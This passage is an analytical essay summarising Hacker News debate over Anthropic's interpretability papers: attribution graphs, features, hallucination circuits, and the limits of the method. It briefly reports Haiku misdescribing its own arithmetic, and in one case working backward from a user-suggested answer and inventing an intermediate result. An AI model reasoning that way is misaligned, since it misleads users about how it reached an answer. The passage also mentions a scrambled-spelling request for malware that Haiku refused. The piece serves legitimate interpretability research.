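That is true of the sampling, but not of the computation that produces the probabilities. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default. The name of the basketball player Michael Jordan activates features for familiar people, which suppress these default features. The unfamiliar name Michael Batkin doesn't suppress them, so the model declines to answer. When the researchers activated the features for known answers, the model said that Batkin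 plays chess. The model's internal state therefore differs between known and unknown answers, and changing that state can cause a hallucination.

dev_throwaway made a different argument. Training fixes all of a model's strategies in advance, as a lossy copy of the data, and only a single token survives from one step to the next. A system that looks up a stored strategy instead of generating one is by definition a database. Philpax corrected the point about the single token, citing Olah's explanation that attention gives later words access to earlier computation. The claim about databases doesn't depend on that point, but it stretches the word a long way. A pocket calculator also stores its method in advance, yet nobody calls it a database of sums. kazinator noted that people have long credited chess programs with strategy, even one from 1968.

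Another user, pas, similarly asked Olah whether any plan is "preplanned" if training fixes everything. Olah agreed that the model learns its circuits in training, but suspected, while calling this very speculative, that it stitches many of them together to produce a single answer, in combinations it need not have seen before. The 2021 definition also involves stitching, but Bender and colleagues describe a system that joins sequences of words, whereas the graphs show one that joins procedures, such as finding an opposite or adding two digits.

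### The dispute over "thinking"

AdieuToLogic wanted Anthropic to justify the word "thinks", but avoided claiming that Claude doesn't think. Without a justification, AdieuToLogic saw little difference between the paper's authors and snake oil sellers. Workaccount2 replied that "thinking" has no solid definition, so using the word colloquially is fair. xp84 had compared such objections to religious zealotry, and AdieuToLogic asked xp84 whether a video game character is thinking when it uses a standard search algorithm to get around obstacles. xp84 found it pointless to sort such poorly understood processes into "thinking" and "not thinking".

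rongrobert observed that we say a car drives rather than runs, to avoid confusing two mechanisms. danielbln answered that planes and birds work differently and yet we say that both fly. cbolton had considered biological metaphors for language models misleading, but was revising that opinion after seeing the inhibitory circuits, which resemble structures in the brain.

Looking at features can't settle the question, because the users disagree about which features would count. AdieuToLogic's request was still reasonable, and Anthropic could have met it with a sentence explaining that "thinks" meant computing intermediate steps, which the experiments support.

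geye1234 argued that no such definition would be enough. We judge that "2+2=4" is correct by considering the content of the thought, not by examining anyone's neurons. The content must therefore be something other than the brain state that goes with it. A computer has only states, so it cannot think. When a screen shows a tiger, it is a human mind that connects the picture to the animal.

Workaccount2 suspected that all we lack is a good enough tool for decoding brain states. og_kalu argued that how we judge a thought doesn't tell us what it is. We judge a program by what appears on the screen, not by the voltages in its transistors, but the voltages still produce the output. geye1234 replied that a thought can be about something, such as a tiger, whereas a brain state isn't about anything.

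og_kalu's objection is correct as far as it goes: the way we check a sum does not tell us what the thought of it consists of. It leaves open how any physical state can be about something, which is a hard problem for brains as well. Although geye1234 never mentions parrots, this argument comes closer to Bender and colleagues than anything else in the thread, because they too hold that the human reader supplies the meaning. It is also out of reach of Anthropic's method. If researchers found a "tiger" feature, geye1234 could say that it was one more state and that the researchers had supplied the tiger.

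### Later comments about parrots

About a week after the papers came out, TeMPOraL (2025) cited them in another Hacker News discussion. Someone had written that a model's words do not refer to internal concepts, and that the model is not aware of doing anything and so cannot explain itself. TeMPOraL answered that researchers can now trace which concepts are active, see how they influence the result and suppress them on demand. TeMPOraL did not know whether current models explain themselves in any meaningful sense, but expected that models could in principle do so no worse than people, whose accounts of their own thinking are also rationalisations after the fact. The 36 + 59 example supports the doubt about current models but is not evidence for the prediction.

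In a separate exchange, MrScruff wrote that people find language models confusing precisely because they are stochastic parrots, and that it is impossible to say how conscious a real parrot is, either. DonHopkins called the phrase a slogan presented as an explanation and asked whether parrots can write and debug code. MrScruff replied that this missed the point. He called the label reductionist and irrelevant, because most people would agree that a real parrot has some inner life, and for all we know a language model has to build a complex model of the world to predict the next token.

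DonHopkins then described the 2021 paper as mainly a critique of the risks of large models, with the parrot as a cautionary metaphor that later spread into popular culture. That is right about the paper's main subject but understates its claim. DonHopkins wrote that people attribute understanding to models "where there may be none", while Bender and colleagues state outright that no actual language understanding takes place.

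MrScruff answered that the label can be "both true and irrelevant". A model does predict the next token from its training data, but this doesn't show how complex the system making the prediction is. This reading also weakens the original claim. Bender and colleagues deny that a model's text is grounded in any model of the world, so a system that had to build one would not be a stochastic parrot in their sense. The label can be both true and irrelevant only if it just means "predicts the next token", and nobody in either discussion needed Anthropic's papers to establish that.

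## How far commenters trusted the method

Anthropic's findings bear on planning and parroting only if the attribution graphs describe what happens inside the model. Some Hacker News users doubted that they do, and a few also doubted Anthropic's motives.

### Selected examples and no general theory

aithrowawaycomm, who had also attacked the rhyming poem, made the broadest criticism. The papers offered a huge pile of suggestive evidence, apparently hand-picked, with vague claims and little effort to build a general theory. aithrowawaycomm called them "pseudoacademic infomercials".

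The examples are hand-picked, and Lindsey and colleagues call them "undoubtedly a biased sample". They present the cases as evidence that a mechanism operates in at least some contexts. One good example is enough for that, so the selection doesn't weaken the claim that Haiku looked up Texas on the Dallas prompt. But ten successes can't show how Haiku usually works, and the blog post suggests a general pattern when it states that "Claude will plan what it will say many words ahead".

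The charge of vagueness is fairer to the central concept, the feature, than to the method, which the papers define in equations. Lindsey and colleagues admit that their notion of a feature "remains fuzzy" and say the field is still searching for the right abstractions.

As for a general theory, Ameisen and colleagues would like to find components and connections that hold for every prompt, and they say that their graphs fall short because each is valid for only one. They did try to go further. Any two features have a fixed connection strength V, which researchers can calculate from the transcoder's weights without running a prompt. The trouble is that many of the strongest connections join features that are never active together, so they never affect anything. One remedy is to look only at features that are active on a narrow task. For addition this gives a sensible general picture, in which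 features for answers ending in 5 receive input from those for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. The other is to adjust the strength using a large sample of text:

adjusted strength of *i* on *j* = V × E[aᵢ aⱼ] / E[aⱼ],

where aᵢ and aⱼ are the activities of the two features and E is the average over the sample. This filters out many meaningless connections, but it also hides any feature that always switches another one off, because the two are never active together. Outside arithmetic, the researchers mostly found the connections hard to understand.

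### Labels chosen by the researchers

miraculixx accused the researchers of labelling things as they would prefer them to be. Another comment, addressed to Olah, called a feature's label "entirely speculative", an interpretation and not something the model knows.

People choose the labels. Ameisen and colleagues found human labels more reliable than automatic ones, and found no automatic method that grouped the features well enough for their purposes. Some groups contain odd features. The Michael Jordan group includes one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to the basketball player.

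But a label also implies a prediction that an experiment can contradict. For addition, the researchers could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when each feature was active. They also tested features by suppressing them, though the results did not always follow a clear pattern. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6 in "36+59", Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the ones place. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise readers to treat such "numerology" with some skepticism.

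In June 2026, in the discussion of _jayhack_'s article, paulfharrison defended features, comparing the method to factor rotation, a statistical technique that redescribes data so that each factor involves only a few variables. Since this often works, paulfharrison suggested, there seem to be "natural" concepts that researchers observe rather than invent.

A test by Ameisen and colleagues makes this harder to believe. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, and larger transcoders tended to have narrower features. Only the group of features that the researchers put together represents the general concept of saying "during". The individual features may still represent something real, such as different contexts for "during", but how finely they divide it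 depends partly on the transcoder's size.

### Is 50 percent a coin toss?

miraculixx also picked out a number. The replacement model was 50 percent accurate, which was just a fancy way of saying that its results were pure chance, "like throwing a coin".

The figure is the share of the harder test prompts on which the replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original. A coin has two sides, whereas a language model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a random guess would match the original with a probability of

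1 / 50,000 = 0.00002, or 0.002 percent.

On 1,000 prompts, random guessing would produce 0.02 matches on average, and the replacement model would produce about 500. Always guessing a common word such as "the" would beat random guessing but still match on far fewer than half of the prompts.

Still, replacing the MLP layers changes the model's first choice on half of the prompts, and even where the two models agree, they may have reached the same token in different ways. But the researchers draw their graphs from the corrected version, so the 50 percent match measures how well the transcoder works without corrections, not what share of the published explanations is right. The figure also doesn't apply to Haiku, where the transcoder's reconstruction error was nearly twice as large.

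The same paper contains better material for a sceptic, which nobody in the main thread mentioned. Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the corrected version and the original 18-layer model in the same way and compared the effects. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew with each layer, particularly in the size of the effects. The researchers conclude that their descriptions may be accurate only at a very coarse level.

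### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues found the method satisfying on about a quarter of prompts. On those, a trained researcher can spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and usually has the overall picture in one to two hours, though checking it can take longer. Even on these prompts, they write, their account covers only a small fraction of what the model does.

Error terms account for part of the rest. Ameisen and colleagues give each graph a completeness score, which measures how much of the input to its important nodes comes from features rather than errors. Their graph for "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", scored 0.80. Pruning lowers the score because the removed nodes count as errors. For a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, and one with the default 55 nodes scored 0.70.

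Sometimes the error terms hide everything of interest. The researchers asked Haiku for password-stealing software, using scrambled spelling and capitals, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace what triggered the refusal.

Attention causes a different problem. In one example, Haiku was asked to choose the year in which World War II ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. According to the graph, it answered "B" because of a feature that is active on text following "(B)". That doesn't explain how Haiku identified 1945 as the correct year. Other experiments found features that mark the correct option, and the researchers suspect that attention uses these to find the answer, but the graph treats the attention pattern as fixed, so it doesn't show this step.

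The same thing happens with a much simpler prompt: "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to it. The reason is presumably that "Sally" had followed "Aunt" before, which is how induction heads work. When paraschopra suggested induction heads as an explanation for the "habogink" results, nobody mentioned that Anthropic's method cannot trace how these heads determine which words to attend to.

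The cross-layer transcoder can also simplify too much. On the prompt about Copenhagen, a separate transcoder for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other in turn. The cross-layer transcoder merged the repeated features, which made the graph easier to read but hid this interaction. If the original model works that way, the simpler graph misrepresents it.

Commenters noticed two real weaknesses, that the examples were selected and that people chose the labels. They missed the success rate of about a quarter, the error terms and the fixed attention patterns, all of which would have made a stronger case against the method. This may be because few of them got far into the papers. pas opened the interactive version and at first found it "completely incomprehensible". trhway quoted the blog post's statement that the method must improve before it can handle thousands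 of words, but was mainly interested in the suggestion that AI might help interpret the results.

### Refusing by default

Many commenters admired the work. cadamsdotcom's favourite finding was that Claude declines to answer by default, and that features for known entities, such as Michael Jordan, switch this default off. cadamsdotcom wrote that many processes in cells work the same way, running as fast as they can while inhibitors hold them back. Olah also saw parallels and mentioned Uri Alon, a biologist who studies patterns that recur in networks of genes and proteins. Lindsey and colleagues describe the Dallas example with one of Alon's terms, "coherent feedforward loop", which means a direct route that runs alongside an indirect one to the same result.

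rcxdude gave a reason why refusal might work this way. To detect directly that it doesn't know something, a model would have to recognise every possible kind of nonsense. It is much easier to recognise what is familiar and treat everything else as unknown.

gradascent was less impressed. If refusal is the default, why does Claude never say "I don't know", even when it clearly has no idea? Someone replied with a passage from the blog post: Claude may recognise a name without knowing anything else about the person, and this can be enough to switch off the refusal.

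Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active. When the researchers suppressed these strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. It had also declined when they asked about Josh Batson, one of their co-authors, whose name activated none of these features.

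This mechanism explains how such a mistake can happen, but gradascent was complaining about how often it happens, which a few examples can't show. The account of the mechanism is also incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues say they have probably found only part of the mechanism.

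zerop wanted to know whether Claude could show users how likely it was to be hallucinating. The Karpathy example suggests that this would be difficult. The "known answer" features were weaker than for Jordan, which might have served as a warning, but they were active for an answer that was false. They seem to track whether a name is familiar, which is not the same as knowing the answer.

### Peer review and commercial interest

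The first commenter predicted that the paper would become a classic. Another asked what this prediction was based on, since no scientific journal had reviewed the paper. Anthropic published both papers on its own research site. Ameisen and colleagues thank 35 people for comments on an early version, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Neel Nanda, who leads similar research at Google DeepMind. Such comments are useful, but authors choose these readers and are free to ignore their criticism.

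Agreement with other research is better evidence. Nikankin and colleagues had already studied individual neurons and found that models add numbers by combining several rough methods. Ferrando and colleagues had used sparse autoencoders, an older tool, to find features for known and unknown entities.

rob74 thought that a company studying its own product would be tempted to make it sound like more than it is, and noted that Anthropic had even given its model a human name. dev_throwaway went further, writing that pretending models are intelligent brings in investors and that the paper served this purpose.

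Anthropic has a conflict of interest, but many of the results are unflattering. Haiku misdescribed its own arithmetic and credited Karpathy with someone else's paper. In another case, it worked backward from an answer the user had suggested and made up an intermediate result that would lead to it. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that their method could easily miss a dangerous computation, so a search that found nothing would be only weak evidence that a model is safe. The commercial interest is easier to see in the blog post, which is confidently worded and simplifies the Dallas example.

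### A closed model and one model family

kittikitti asked what the point was if Claude was closed and everyone had to take Anthropic's word for it. ctoth answered that similar tools might be useful for open models and that the research could show others where to look. kittikitti wasn't satisfied: could outsiders use those tools on Claude, and was the difference between Claude and open models trivial?

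The thread also cited an earlier Hacker News post by PaulPauls, who had spent a lot of time and money trying to reproduce interpretability research from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind on Llama 3.2, an open-weight model from Meta. The project showed that outsiders could build interpretability tools, but PaulPauls had finished it about four months before Anthropic published its circuit tracing papers, so it could not test them. probably_wrong blamed the scientific community for accepting OpenAI's claims about GPT-3 without access to the model, and hoped that scientists would one day demand verifiable results.

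Another commenter wondered how many of the conclusions applied only to Claude and wanted to see tests on Llama and DeepSeek. Both papers study only Anthropic's models, so they do not show whether the conclusions apply to other models.

Anthropic answered part of this with the circuit tracing tools it released on 29 May 2025. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski built them in Anthropic's fellowship programme, with Ameisen and Lindsey as mentors. Users can draw graphs, and can also change features to see how the output changes. The team had already used the tools to study multi-step reasoning and shared features between languages in Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b.

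That lets outsiders check the method, but not the results for Haiku. They also need a transcoder for each model they want to study. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model takes about 210 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. They estimate 3,844 hours for one with 5 million features and a 9-billion-parameter model. A university group could afford this, but the cost rises quickly with model size.

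Neuronpedia, the website that hosts the graph explorer, later published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind. Because Anthropic took part, this check was only partly independent, but competitors and non-profit groups were now using the method.

By 2026 researchers had traced open models with up to 14 billion parameters, and the question about Claude proved worth asking. The Qwen-3 models that Hanna and Ameisen studied mostly produced a rhyme by drawing on earlier text, whereas Haiku had selected a rhyme in advance and written the line to reach it. The disagreement between Jacopin and Nainani's team over the small Gemma model suggests that the choice of tool may matter too.

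Progress on attention has been slower. Ameisen and colleagues suggested tracing pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the position it attends to, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. In July 2025 Olah returned to the problem of describing transformers, including their attention layers, in terms of features. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) presents this as preliminary work, comparable to a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Maar and colleagues have since traced the planned rhyme in Gemma2 9B to two attention heads, but they had to study the heads directly.

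### The "black box" thread of June 2026

By June 2026 the argument had shifted to who deserved credit for the research. camelmel dismissed _jayhack_'s article as inaccurate and written by a language model. According to camelmel, researchers had known since BERT, a Google model from 2018, that language models contain representations people can interpret. camelmel wrote that circuits research did not come from Anthropic either, and that most of the core papers were from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and universities. In camelmel's view, Anthropic mainly produced blog posts with "poorly supported but hype-able analogies" between language models and biological intelligence.

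_jayhack_ replied that the article was written by hand and that a language model had only adapted it from a thread on X. _jayhack_ added that the article did not claim Anthropic had invented the field, and that it was an overview of some ideas that were working, not a literature review.

Anthropic does not claim in its papers to have invented the field. Ameisen and colleagues write that their work is most similar to that of two earlier groups, which also used transcoders to draw a graph for each prompt. They list what they added: features that span layers, error terms, a different way of pruning and a better interface. camelmel is right that the idea of circuits is older than Anthropic, but Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, helped introduce it while at OpenAI.

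The complaint about analogies is harder to assess. viccis also objected to the word "biology" in the paper's title and suspected marketing. Lindsey and colleagues use the word mainly to compare research methods, and warn readers not to take their comparison of features with cells too literally. In the 2025 thread, wrs, who had worked with both molecular biologists and language model researchers, thought the analogy was pretty good. Biologists cannot explain a cell from quantum mechanics alone, so they use concepts such as enzymes and receptors, which are imperfect and need constant revision. wrs added that language model researchers don't yet have even a rough equivalent of enzymes, and that the paper was progress towards one.
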